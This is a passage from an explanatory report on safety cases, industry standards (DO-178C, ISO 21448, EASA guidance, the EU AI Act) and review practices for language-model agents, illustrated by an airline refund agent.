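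The airline can avoid some of these difficulties by counting failures of whole requests instead of steps. Dividing the desk into layers may require more testing. To keep the total failure rate below 15 per million in the worst case, each of three layers would have to fail in fewer than 5 runs per million. Confirming that takes 600,000 runs without a failure instead of 200,000. Layers save testing mainly when one of them is an ordinary program and reviewers can establish its guarantee by reading its code.

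The proof that three layers are necessary also starts from three kinds of safety, one of which concerns physical movement, so it is more convincing for robots than for agents that handle refunds. The contracts cover only safety, so a layer that blocked every action could satisfy them.

### What standards ask of learned components

Companies in some industries have to show that their systems meet published standards, most of which predate language models. DO-178C, the current standard for aviation software, calls for predictable behaviour, extensive testing, and tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. For the most critical software, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A refund rule with four conditions joined by "or" needs only five such tests. The same measure means very little for a language model, because every input goes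 through the same few kinds of arithmetic, so a single request can exercise most of the code that runs the model.

IEC 61508 requires more careful development and a lower failure rate when a failure would do more harm. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers cases in which every component works as designed but the vehicle still behaves unsafely. Rabanser and his Princeton co-signatories consider these cases directly analogous to the failures of agents, and argue that adapting such standards to agents would fill a gap in current guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles.

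Aviation's main standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, is late. A joint committee of two standards bodies has been working on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's list of documents, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A companion document on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is due in mid-2027.

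The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules for AI. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI, from tools that only process information to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work with them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers two common kinds of machine learning and leaves generative AI, including language models, to a later extension. The agency published a broader concept paper in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes the paper as an exploration for the industry, so it is not yet binding.

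The first AI systems that EASA approves are likely to be much simpler than agents. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) names two candidates: a system that warns when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway and one that detects other aircraft.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, is not specific to one industry. It considers three ways to combine AI with a *safety function*, the part of a system that prevents or limits harm:

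- AI performs the safety function itself, as when the model alone decides whether a refund is allowed.
- A conventional safety function protects against errors by the AI, as a gate does.
- AI helps to develop the safety function, as when a model writes a refund program that people then check.

A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its part on practical examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the series applies to every type of AI unless it states otherwise, so language models fall within its general scope. That general scope does not specify what evidence would justify using a language model to control an emergency shutdown.

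By late 2026, none of these documents had given engineers an established way to approve a language-model agent that performs a safety function itself. The other two arrangements are much closer to existing practice, because the component that prevents harm is ordinary software. EASA takes a similar view of AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should meet requirements that match the risk if the company relies on the output without that check.

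### Duties under the law

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. For *high-risk* systems, it requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. A safety case can organise much of this evidence, although the Act does not explicitly require one. In response to the Act's requirements, EASA has proposed specifications that would apply them to aviation.

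The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into certain products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so organisations need to check which dates now apply.

An airline's refund agent probably would not count as high-risk under the Act, but an agent that decides who receives public benefits would. A program like Robodebt might fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A benefits agency that replaced such a program with an agent would therefore take on new legal duties, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than the program had.

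Ordinary law also applies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about claiming a reduced bereavement fare. The Princeton submission cites the case as establishing that organisations are responsible for what their agents produce. A small-claims decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but an airline would be unwise to rely on blaming its agent as a defence.

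### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics object that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to use the system, and their task is to show that it is safe. They can end up writing a long document that satisfies an auditor without improving the system. Lee and colleagues mention a related criticism from the studies they reviewed, that safety cases should put reducing risk ahead of compliance.

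In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the most important dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An airline could make the same mistake by assuming an agent is safe because it has handled refunds for six months without a complaint.

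Language models could make the paperwork problem worse. Lee and colleagues report that models can already draft the structure of a safety case, but that people must review the draft to make it accurate and link it to real evidence. If the same model handles the refunds, judges the test runs and drafts the safety case, one misunderstanding could affect all three.

Supporters of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can counter the bias. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case before approval, and that a shared registry store the approved versions. This can work only if the reviewers have access to the run records and are free to reject the system. Reviewers whom the airline chooses and pays may hesitate to reject it.

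Reviewers can also look for evidence against the claim, as the assessors did when they switched on a GPS jammer to test whether software worked without GPS. At the refund desk, reviewers might paste old emails into requests, feed the gate an outdated booking record, or search for a payment route that the airline overlooked. The airline should write down beforehand which results would make it withdraw the claim. Otherwise, its staff may explain away each failure as a special case. If the reviewers find nothing, that is still limited evidence, because they checked only what they thought to try.

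A third remedy is to revise the safety case whenever the system changes or an incident occurs. Lee and colleagues recommend linking each claim to live measurements and events that trigger a new check, but warn that continuous revision can produce more evidence than people can handle. If every prompt change requires another 200,000 test runs, staff will be tempted to classify some changes as too small to require retesting.

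A safety case is easier to revise if it records what each claim depends on. Suppose the agent refunds a whole school group when only one pupil has dropped out. The gate's guarantee still holds, because the rules allowed the refund. The airline should first check whether its test requests included group bookings and whether the judge would have detected the mistake. If either answer is no, the airline should withdraw the claim about unrequested refunds and send group bookings to clerks until it has new evidence.
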